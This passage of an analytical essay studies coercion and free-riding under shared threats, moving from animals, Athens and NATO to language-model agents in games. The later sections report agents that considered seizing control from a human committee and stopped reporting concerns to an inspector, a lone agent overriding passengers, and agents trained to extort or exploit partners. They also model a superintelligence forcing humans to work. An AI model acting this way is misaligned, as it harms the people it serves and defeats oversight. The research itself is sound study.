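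However, the threat only has to keep the goby from growing, which is deterrence in Schelling's terms, whereas making a helper work is compellence. Cant expects eviction to work much better against a rival than against a lazy helper, because the rival does active harm and the dominant gains by removing it. A free-rider on the rocket is more like the lazy helper, since killing it does not save the strong agent any money.

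A threat also depends on punishing the right individual. In a model that Cant describes, a dominant evicts one of two subordinates if either misbehaves, and the threat quickly becomes less effective as the dominant evicts the wrong one more often. The same problem arises in the asteroid example if two weak agents can hide whether they have contributed 10 units, and the strong agent is certain to kill one of them if either cheats. A weak agent that expects the other to cheat loses 25 on average by cheating too, since it has an even chance of losing a life worth 50. If it contributes, it loses 10 plus 50 times its chance of being killed by mistake. Contributing is therefore better only if the strong agent kills the wrong one less than 30% of the time.

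Dominant female banded mongooses evict subordinates to limit how many of them breed, but subordinates do not refrain from breeding to avoid eviction. This may be because the threat is inaccurate and mild. Females that don't breed are sometimes evicted too, and evicted females can often return.

### Animals that do not punish

There is little evidence outside fish that dominants force helpers to work. Cant found very little support for pay-to-stay in other species, with rare exceptions such as superb fairy-wrens, although few researchers had done the experiments needed to test it. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females did not punish partners that were absent from the shared nest. But the mice are a poor test of what a dominant agent would do, because such females are more or less equals, and the paper suggests that punishment evolves more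 easily where a dominant animal does not have to fear retaliation.

Meerkats are a better test, because a dominant female can attack her helpers and drive them from the group. Santema and Clutton-Brock (2012), in *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, played recordings of begging pups so that the pups seemed to need more food. If dominants use force to get more help, they should have become more aggressive towards their helpers, but they did not. They also did not become less aggressive when the researchers played calls suggesting that the helpers were feeding the pups more. When the pups seemed hungrier, the dominant females brought them more food themselves. The second view predicts this of a strong agent that cares a great deal about the result and can provide it alone, though a meal for a pup is a much smaller sacrifice than a rocket.

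## What alliances and armies show

Unlike the groups in most experiments, alliances and armies can face a danger that could kill everyone and also have a member strong enough to punish the rest. The stakes are real, but causes are harder to establish because nobody assigns the threats at random.

### The Delian League

In 478 BC, Athens and many other Greek cities formed an alliance to keep fighting the Persian Empire. Historians call it the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury. Thucydides, whose *History of the Peloponnesian War* is the main surviving account, writes that Athens decided which members would supply ships and which would pay money. He puts the first payments at 460 talents. A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, and in a later passage he gives one talent as a month's pay for a warship's crew.

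Athens itself contributed the commanders and a large part of the fleet, so it was not free-riding. In the 460s its general Cimon led the allies to a victory at the river Eurymedon, where the Persian side lost as many as 200 ships. Athens was therefore closer to the strong agent with 60 units, which needs others' resources, than to the one with 150.

Around 470 BC the island of Naxos tried to leave the Delian League. Athens besieged it and forced it back in, and Thucydides calls it the first ally to lose its freedom in breach of the League's rules. Defence against Persia can still explain the siege. If Naxos had left, it would still have benefited from a sea free of Persian warships while others paid for it, and more members might have followed.

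Thucydides partly blames the allies for their weakness against Athens. Most of them disliked serving far from home, so they arranged to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and when these allies later rebelled, they had neither the ships nor the experience to fight.

The formula for fights in *Power Consolidation* shows how quickly this can change the balance. Suppose Athens starts with a fleet of strength 6 and ten allies have fleets of strength 1 each. Every ally that switches to money gives up its fleet and pays for an equal addition to the Athenian one. With α at 4 again, a revolt by all the allies that still have ships has these chances:

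| Allies that pay money | Strength of the other allies | Strength of Athens | Chance that the revolt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 89% |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 11% |

An ally that switches spares its own citizens from service, but all ten allies lose some of their power to resist. The ability to resist Athens was therefore also a public good, and the allies supplied too little of it. They also didn't combine the strength they had. Naxos rebelled alone, and an ally with strength 1 has almost no chance of success in any row of the table.

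Thasos, a rich island in the north, rebelled in about 465 BC after a dispute with Athens over a mine and some trading posts on the mainland. It asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, and Sparta secretly agreed, but an earthquake and a revolt at home kept the Spartans away. In the third year of the siege, Thasos surrendered. It had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships, give up the mine and the mainland posts, and pay Athens both immediately and in the future.

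Athens could punish a city for refusing to contribute without losing the contributor, because a defeated city could still pay. This made its threat easier to believe than a threat to kill the engineers who are building a guidance system, since killing them would end their work on it.

Thasos is the first clear case in which defence against Persia does not explain the demands. Persia had just suffered a heavy defeat, the quarrel was about trade and silver, and knocking down an ally's walls did nothing to keep the Persians out. The regular payments are harder to judge. Large-scale fighting with Persia ended around 450 BC, but Thucydides reports that the Athenian leader Pericles was counting on about 600 talents a year from the allies in 431, just before a war against Sparta. Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, reports that critics accused Pericles of using the allies' money to decorate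 Athens. According to Plutarch, Pericles answered that Athens did not have to account to the allies for the money as long as the city kept the Persians away.

That answer is partly convincing, because the fleet may have been all that kept the Persians away. But it would justify the payments for as long as Persia existed, and it doesn't explain the amount. In 428 BC envoys from Mytilene, one of the few allies that still had its own navy, asked Sparta to help them revolt. They said they had followed Athens willingly until they saw it relax its hostility to Persia and start subduing its allies, though they had every reason to describe Athens this way when they needed Sparta's help.

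The League also shows why a weak state in the asteroid example should care whether its 10 units buy a rocket or a permanent stock of nuclear interceptors. The interceptors could be used against the people who paid for them, which isn't possible with a rocket that has left the Earth.

### NATO and the threat to leave

In Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1964, NATO's larger members tended to bear the heavier burden. Several small countries now spend a larger share of GDP on defense than the United States. The German broadcaster DW reports that Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway did so in 2025, when the United States spent 3.19%. The United States still accounted for 59% of the alliance's total spending, down from 64% a year earlier.

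At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies promised to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. The earlier target, set in 2014, was 2%. According to NATO (2026), at least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence and up to 1.5% is for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure. Each ally must submit annual plans, and a review will follow in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

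| Core defence spending | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| European allies and Canada, share of GDP | 2.3% | 2.53% |
| European allies and Canada, share of NATO's total | 40.7% | 42.7% |
| Allies at 3.5% of GDP or more | 4 | 5 |
| Allies below 2% | 3 | 1 |

Most of these figures come from *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian research centre ICDS of data NATO released in July. Lithuania is expected to spend the largest share of GDP in 2026, at 5.33%, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. NATO first reported that every ally had reached 2% in 2025, but the revised data put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below that level. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will meet the pledge's separate 1.5% target this year.

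American officials have backed these demands with threats. In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. He also said that his country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether others met their targets, CSIS reports. In July President Trump was considering penalties for allies that fell short, according to *Trump eyeing penalties on NATO allies not hitting defense dues* (Quarshie, 2026). At the Ankara summit that month all the allies, including the United States, reaffirmed that an attack on one is an attack on all (NATO, *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, 2026). But when a reporter asked Trump on 2 December whether he would honour that commitment, Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, he avoided a direct answer and talked about how much more the allies were spending (the Estonian broadcaster ERR, *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse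 kinnitamisest*, 2026).

These are threats to withhold protection, whereas Athens threatened to attack. Suppose an ally values its survival at 50 and has a 5% chance of being conquered by an outside enemy if the strong agent protects it, or 20% if it doesn't. Losing protection would lower the ally's expected value by 7.5, so it would contribute up to 7.5 to keep it. A threat to destroy the ally puts nearly all of the 50 at risk. If the outside enemy disappears, the threat to withhold protection becomes worthless, but the threat to attack still works just as well. A leader that could only withdraw protection could not have kept collecting from its allies after the fighting with Persia stopped, as Athens could.

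A threat to leave is also more believable in NATO than in the asteroid example. The strong agent can't let the asteroid hit only the states that haven't contributed. The danger in NATO is only partly shared, because the United States can move troops out of Germany and remain fairly safe itself. The treaty also doesn't set the number of soldiers the United States must keep in Europe, so withdrawing some is a smaller step than refusing to fight.

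The two kinds of threat can overlap. In January 2025 Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally. By July 2026 he was threatening to withdraw troops from Europe if there was no deal on the island, according to *Trump threatens troop withdrawals if deal on Greenland isn't struck* (Hallas, 2026). The agreement that followed in September gave American forces wider access but left Greenland's status unchanged, as Fakti.bg's *Trump* (2026) reports. The island has a base that matters for missile defence, so the demand had some connection with the common danger, more than the mine on Thasos did. But it came a year after the allies had agreed to the 5% target, and they may have learned from it that spending more does not end the demands.

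In late November Trump was still linking American troop numbers to allied behaviour. When asked whether he would cut the roughly 80,000 troops in Europe, he said he felt "a little bit differently" because of progress on Greenland, higher spending and planned purchases of 750 F-35 fighters, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Urges Putin to End Aggression*. The United States has delayed the results of its force review past a provisional deadline of 1 December.

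### Did the pressure cause the spending?

AP's *Trump won big spending promises from NATO last year* (2026) describes the 2025 pledge as allies largely giving in to Trump's demands. They probably would not have chosen a figure as high as 5% of GDP without American pressure. However, a pledge is not the same as actual spending, which had begun to rise before the pledge.

According to CSIS, European allies and Canada increased their inflation-adjusted defense spending by 33% between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6% a year. Between 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 2025, they increased it by 54%, or about 15% a year. Trump was president for half of the first period and also complained about allied spending then. Spending rose by more than 19% in both 2024 and 2025, so it was already growing this fast before he returned to office and before the summit in The Hague. But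 European governments could see in 2024 that he might win, so fear of his return may have had some effect even then.

The countries nearest Russia spend the most on defence, but they could be responding either to Russia or to the American threat to leave, since they would also suffer most if the United States left. Spain, at the other end of the continent, faced the same American demands but refused the 5% target and spent about 2% of GDP in 2025. This suggests that American pressure has little effect where the danger seems remote.

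An ally may also spend more because it believes the threat and has given up on American protection. Its budget then looks the same as if it had complied, but the effect on its later independence is different. The Greek cities that paid Athens were left with no means of defending themselves. A European country that buys its own weapons becomes harder to pressure, unless those weapons depend on American parts and software.

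### Allies that fear each other

Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* offers a different reason why weak allies might contribute more than their share. In its model, the uneven sharing that Olson expected can reverse if the allies might later fight each other.

Two allies face an outsider. Each of the three divides its resources between fighting and everything else, and a side's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on fighting. The winners take what the losers haven't spent, and each ally's portion depends on how much it contributed. The alliance breaks down with probability *v*, in which case all three fight each other.

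In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the stronger ally has 46% of all resources, the weaker ally 29% and the outsider 25%. If the total is 100 units, their formulas give these contributions:

| Chance that the alliance breaks down (*v*) | Stronger ally spends | Weaker ally spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 of its 46 units | 0.4 of its 29 units |
| 0.5 | 16.4 of its 46 units | 13.0 of its 29 units |

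With no risk of a breakdown, the weaker ally leaves almost everything to the stronger one, as Olson predicted. With an even chance of a breakdown, the weaker ally spends almost 45% of what it has, while the stronger ally spends just over 35%. The weaker ally now needs forces to protect itself from its partner, and those forces also help against the outsider. The stronger ally can therefore cut its own contribution a little. In this example, the weaker ally gives the larger share once *v*, the chance of a breakdown, is above one in three.

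As long as the alliance holds together, its chance of beating the outsider also rises, from 42% to 54%. Niou and Zeigler add that some rivalry can leave the allies better off by stopping them from free-riding on each other, although it also makes the alliance more likely to collapse.

This can happen without a threat from the strong agent, because the possibility of a fight is enough. But the extra contributions have to be weapons that the weaker ally keeps. A Greek city that sent money to Athens gained no protection from Athens. The model fits Mytilene better, since it had kept its navy. Niou and Zeigler quote its envoys as saying, "Only a balance of mutual fear guarantees an alliance." In the asteroid example, paying into a rocket fund wouldn't protect a weak state from the strong agent, so rivalry alone wouldn't make the weak state pay.

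Niou and Zeigler don't test their prediction statistically, but they suggest that it explains why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have raised their defence budgets as doubts have grown about whether NATO would defend them. Later figures seem to fit the prediction even better, with Lithuania at more than 5% of GDP. However, *v* in the model is the chance that allies attack each other, whereas the Baltic states fear that NATO won't defend them. They are also next to Russia, which would be reason enough to arm. The article also cites research by Zeigler which found that about three-quarters of rebel alliances in civil wars were between groups that had fought each other or had opposing ideologies. That shows that rivals form alliances, but not that the weaker partner contributes a larger share.

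### Armies that threaten their own soldiers

Soldiers under attack have a free-rider problem. Each is safer if he runs while the others hold the line, but if enough of them run, the line breaks and they can all be killed. Some armies respond by threatening to shoot those who run.

Lyall and Zhukov (2025) studied the effects of such threats in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*. Some armies place units called blocking detachments behind the front to stop soldiers from leaving. Lyall and Zhukov count them in a third of the armies that have fought wars since 1800.

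Their most detailed evidence is from the Soviet army in the Second World War. They combined personnel records with the service histories of about 25,000 officers of the NKVD, the Soviet security police, whose job was to find and punish disloyal soldiers. Most files on the blocking detachments themselves are still secret, so they used the number of these officers in a division as a proxy for how much coercion its soldiers faced. The data cover 1,048 divisions month by month from 1941 to 1945. The analysis accounts for differences in the usual level of losses between divisions, battles and months, and adjusts for factors such as the soldiers' age and ethnicity.

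| Outcome | Estimated change when the number of NKVD officers doubles (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Missing in action | −1.4 |
| Taken prisoner | −0.2 |
| Deserted | −0.06 |
| Killed | +0.52 |
| Received a medal for valour | −0.34 |

The NKVD sent more officers to divisions where it expected trouble with desertion. This should make closely watched divisions look worse at keeping soldiers, so it probably doesn't explain why fewer of their soldiers went missing.

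The increase in deaths should be read with care because all the figures except those for medals are shares of a division's recorded losses. If fewer soldiers go missing, the share killed rises even if no more of them die. Lyall and Zhukov estimate that in an average division, doubling the officers meant about two fewer soldiers missing each month and three more killed. They multiplied the change in the share missing by the average number missing, and the change in the share killed by the average number killed. Applied to the same total, the two changes would mean almost three fewer missing for each extra death. The choice of calculation doesn't affect the direction of the results, but the claim that coercion killed more soldiers than it kept from fleeing depends on it.

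Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one.

| Division's records | 168th | 90th |
|---|---|---|
| Killed, September | 30.6% | 11.6% |
| Missing, September | 54% | 73% |
| Killed, October | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Taken prisoner, October | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Medals for valour, October | 1.8% | 5% |

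The 168th retreated in fairly good order and attacked repeatedly, which slowed the German advance. The 90th recorded only one counterattack in six weeks. Its commanders preferred to stay in their defences because an advance would give soldiers a chance to slip away. The 90th won more medals, partly because many of its soldiers fought hard to escape.

The same pattern appears in 526 land battles between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer soldiers missing and more killed and wounded. They also lost a larger part of their original strength, so the extra deaths are not just a result of measuring losses as shares. These armies lost more soldiers relative to enemy losses, so forcing soldiers to stay did not make up for their deaths by killing more of the enemy.

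Countries that used blocking detachments won 27.8% of their wars and lost 42%. Other countries won 37.3% and lost 30%. After adjusting for differences such as national power, Lyall and Zhukov estimate that the chance of victory was 50 percentage points lower for countries that used blocking detachments. This is about five times the unadjusted gap, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. They don't claim the effect is causal, since an army that is already losing may turn to blocking detachments in desperation.

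### Are forced contributions worse?

Whether threats increase total effort depends on what people would have done without them. Lyall and Zhukov argue that coercion makes soldiers behave more alike. Reluctant soldiers obey for fear of being shot if they run, while keen ones stop showing initiative because they might be punished for anything unusual. Suppose threats make everybody work at 80% of full effort. They increase the total only if fewer than 80% of people would have worked willingly. An army close to collapse may well be below that level, but a team of engineers who know an asteroid is coming probably isn't.

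The Soviet data give only a rough idea of how much effort coercion destroys, because medals depend on what commanders choose to reward. In an average month, 16.4% of a division's soldiers received a medal for valour, so a fall of 0.34 percentage points is a loss of about 2% each time the number of officers doubles. That is far less than the one-third loss at which the weak agents in the asteroid example could no longer fund the rocket by themselves. But lost effort could do more harm to a rocket project than to an army, because an engineer who notices a fault in the guidance system and keeps quiet could ruin the mission, while an infantryman who does exactly as he is told is still useful.

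Coercion also takes willing contributors away from the shared task. In Soviet regiments, blocking companies of roughly 100 soldiers each guarded the rear instead of fighting at the front.

Coercion can also make commanders careless with the soldiers they force to fight. The general commanding the 168th ordered many attacks without first shelling the enemy, even when he had artillery and his subordinates thought shelling was necessary. Lyall and Zhukov found considerable evidence that the presence of the NKVD encouraged such attacks. A commander whose soldiers can refuse has to plan attacks that they will agree to join. Similarly, a strong agent that can always demand another 10 units has less reason to spend the first 100 well, although it would also die if the rocket were wasted.

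## What AI agents do in shared survival games

Researchers can run the same game with AI agents hundreds of times and change who has power over whom, which is impossible with historical cases such as Athens's siege of Naxos.

### Agents trained on a shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in organisations. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. Training rewards every agent for the whole organisation's result, regardless of its own contribution. If agents carried this shared goal over to new situations, they would have no reason to make each other contribute in their place. Similarly, a strong agent that valued the weak agents' resources as much as its own would gain nothing by forcing them to contribute instead.

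To see how the training carried over, Zarov and colleagues tested versions of the model, saved at different points, in group games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, each agent decided how many of its tokens to give to a common pot. Some games also had a stage in which agents could punish.

| Training steps | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
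|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% |

Agents in every version of the game contributed generously at first. But from step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round of 71% of the games without punishment, up from 23% at step 100. Sharing a reward in training was therefore not enough to stop free-riding, but the possibility of punishment was enough. In describing the game, Zarov and colleagues don't specify which agents could punish which, and they mention no agent with more power than the rest. The result is therefore evidence for enforcement in general, but it doesn't show what happens when one strong agent does all the punishing and contributes nothing.

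The agents also became worse at a task that depends on trust. In a stag hunt, each of eight agents chose between a stag, which paid off only if at least six chose it, and a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens. Between steps 50 and 200, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from almost three out of three to about one and a half. In their reasoning, the agents wrote more about how safe the hare was and how unsure they were of the others, but the reasoning did not become more selfish. The weak agents have the same doubts about each other when the strong agent has only 60 units.

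### The crew that runs out of air

In the test closest to a shared survival problem, eight agents are trapped underwater with too little breathing gas to last until rescue. If two leave, those two will die, but the other six can survive. The agents can draw lots, but nothing forces anyone to accept the result.

Up to step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs. Early versions were too willing to leave, and at step 50 an average of 0.73 agents per run died unnecessarily because more than two left. From step 150, this average fell to between 0.03 and 0.30. At step 200, the crew failed in two of 30 runs. Most of the agents picked by lot refused to leave, nobody volunteered in their place, and the gas ran out on the seventh day with six or seven agents still aboard. One of the agents picked had offered to leave if the group agreed, but the group let that agent decide.

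A strong agent would find it hard to solve this problem with a threat. In the asteroid example, a weak agent gives up 10 units to save its own life, worth 50, but here it would have to give up its life, so a threat of death gives a selfish agent no reason to leave. The strong agent could instead throw someone out. That would save as much gas as a voluntary departure, so, unlike with the guidance engineers, the strong agent would have no reason to hold back if someone refused to leave. No agent in the experiment could throw another out.

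Zarov and colleagues also gave every agent the chance to take control from a human committee, in 300 runs with eight agents each. None did, although 88% to 98% of agents, depending on the version, considered it in their reasoning. Agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector at step 50, but from step 100 onwards they did so in at most 7% of runs. If one agent in such a group threatened the others, people outside might not hear about it.

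### Punishing the wrong agent

Punishment doesn't always make language models contribute. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game in which four agents each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Each token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent. After seeing what the others gave, an agent could pay to punish them. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but lowered the AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the model.

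The models often punished the wrong agents. Some targeted the most conspicuous contributor at the start of the game, when there was nothing yet to retaliate for. Such mistakes weaken a threat, as in Cant's model of eviction. If the strong agent killed contributors as often as refusers, its threat would give the others no reason to contribute, however many it killed.

The models in this experiment were fairly small. One had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and another had 32 billion. Avalon-M1 has 120 billion and had trained in groups. The results could differ because of model size, group training, or the rules of the two games.

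More reasoning may make agents less willing to contribute without punishment. In the version of the game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the pot grows by a factor of 1.6 before the players share it equally. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, gave about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini gave about 5.4. The two models, both from 2024, also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

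### One agent with more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests groups of language-model agents that share a resource they can exhaust. In the equal version, all the agents decide how much to take at the same time. In the unequal versions, three subordinates choose first, and a dominant "boss" or "king" sees what they took and can then exploit what is left. Across eleven language models, adding a dominant agent reduced the group's survival rate by up to 87.3% and its total payoff by up to 73.5%.

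These are the largest falls, so they don't describe a typical model. But they are evidence against the view that a strong agent will look after a shared resource because it has so much to lose. A dominant agent that moves last can profit from the others' restraint without threatening anybody, just as the strong agent in the asteroid example can take money without making a threat. The cases differ because a lake that others are trying to preserve may survive one more catch, whereas the strong agent in the asteroid example knows exactly what will happen if nobody pays for the rocket.

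An agent may also take command because it has no equals to consult. In 2025 a small research team put agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on an imaginary island after a plane crash. The agents had robot bodies and had to keep ten injured or hungry human passengers alive until rescue. Food and other supplies were limited, and scripted events such as an animal attack or a fight made survival harder. Three runs had a single agent and three had a team of three, and each run lasted up to 30 steps. The researchers sorted the agents' actions into types of behaviour and had another model rate unusual ones for ethical concern, openness, safety and deception.

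The lone agent took charge in nearly 70% of its actions. After two passengers fought, it announced a command structure and appointed a deputy without asking anyone. The three agents in the team spent more time exchanging messages, often duplicated each other's work, and sometimes disagreed about who was still alive. They were also more likely to let the passengers make decisions, including who should get water first. But some of them overrode the group and described this as helping.

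The published examples contain orders but no threats of harm, and the agents had no burdens of their own to shift onto the passengers. The game's setup may also have led the lone agent to take command, since it couldn't discuss anything with the passengers and was instructed to focus on acting rather than seeking consensus. With only three runs of each kind, the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from the number of agents, these instructions or chance.

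### How agents can learn to extort

An AI agent may start extorting others because training rewards it for doing so, even if nobody tells it to. Suppose a strong agent loses 5 units when it imposes an embargo on a weak agent that refuses to hand over resources. The weak agent learns from the embargo and hands over 10 units in every later round. The embargo is a loss of 5 if training scores the strong agent only on that round, but a net gain of 35 over five rounds starting with the embargo, so training on the five-round score makes embargoes more likely.

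Most training methods miss this gain because each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its surroundings. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this is a mistake when several agents learn together, because each has to adapt to the others while they are changing too.

Opponent shaping trains an agent to take account of how its actions change what others learn. An early method, called LOLA, dates from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own settings, θ₁, to increase its payoff *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's settings, θ₂, as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase

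*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next round of learning will make. Since that change depends partly on what the LOLA learner does now, it can steer its partner.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary learners usually learn not to cooperate. Two LOLA learners instead developed tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does. But LOLA needs information about how its partner learns, and it predicts only one update ahead. Later methods avoid both limits by letting the agent play through many of its partner's updates and scoring it on its total reward.

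Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied this idea to language models. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, in simple two-player games. One copy, the partner, updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five of these 20-round blocks, so its score included the effects of its partner's learning. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

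| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for long enough to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it again. This earned it more than any zero-determinant strategy could have. The partner had learned to act against its own interest, since it could have earned at least 1.00 per round by never cooperating. A weak agent that is forced to contribute, by contrast, is choosing the less harmful of its options.

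Chicken is closer to a situation where either of two agents could buy the rocket, but each would prefer that the other did. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up giving way, but which one varied between runs. The shaper stopped giving way early in training, so its partner always did. Neither agent had to threaten the other verbally or have more power. But the same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where the shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, so the effect of shaping depends on what the shaper gains from it.

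Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested partners with different initial chances of cooperating, and the shaper exploited all of them. However, the agents had only two actions and couldn't talk, and the partners weren't trying to shape anyone. The method also only works if the partner survives to learn, so if a strong agent kills a weak one, only agents that are watching can learn to contribute.

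### Would a superintelligence prey on the weak?

A superintelligence, an AI system with abilities far beyond those of the best humans, might not need training of this kind to see that threats can benefit it. Thompson (2025) asks in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* whether a superintelligence that cared nothing for human welfare would take everything people have. In the model, the superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

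If humans can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence does better by buying the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less, so the superintelligence has a reason to take only part of their zinc.

The case most like the asteroid example is the one in which humans can neither punish nor leave. The superintelligence can steal everything now, after which people produce less because they expect to lose it, or it can tax them lightly enough that they keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year after that, and *T* what it gets each year from the tax. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a payment next year compared with the same payment today. It prefers the tax when

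δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the ten weak agents produce a total of 150 units a year. Stealing brings the strong agent 150 units in the first year and 30 in each later year, while a tax brings in 100 every year. The strong agent prefers the tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.42. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than that, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

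A shared danger weakens this argument, because even a patient agent may take everything now if it doubts that anyone will survive. If the asteroid is due before the second year's taxes and there is a 40% chance that anyone survives it, the threshold rises to 0.64. At a 20% chance, it rises to 0.78.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it cares little about the future. But the superintelligence could still coerce people a great deal without causing the worst outcome. In the tax case, it never pays for anything, and people have no say in how much it takes. Thompson accepts this, and argues that an AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and care for them to the extent that this raised their output.

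The model also leaves out a threat that could make the weak agents worse off than the tax does. In the model, they produce less once they expect to lose everything, but the strong agent could keep them working by threatening to kill anyone who slows down. For example, it could leave each weak agent 2 units a year to live on, collect the other 130 and spend 20 on watching them.

| Strong agent's choice | First year | Each later year | Total value if δ = 0.9 |
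|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Steal everything | 150 | 30 | 420 |
| Tax | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Force people to work | 110 | 110 | 1,100 |

Forced labour beats the tax for the dominant agent in every year, so its patience doesn't protect the weak agents. The quality of their work could protect them, because the tax would be slightly better if forced workers produced just 7% less. Thompson adds that a ruler may gain by accepting limits on what it can take, because people then invest more. This argument is strongest for skilled work like that of the guidance engineers.

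In the model's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing only enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal, and offer to produce more if the superintelligence pays in advance. It accepts if it is patient enough. For example, if trade is worth 100 to it and ignoring humans is worth 60, it pays when a unit received later is worth at least 0.6 of a unit now.

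This result depends on the superintelligence gaining more from trade than from robbing people who have little. Thompson assumes the opposite in the tax case. The result also assumes that the superintelligence can only trade, steal or walk away. If it could order people to produce more or die, refusing to produce would no longer protect them. The threat would be fairly credible, because the superintelligence would lose almost nothing by killing someone who produces only enough to live on.
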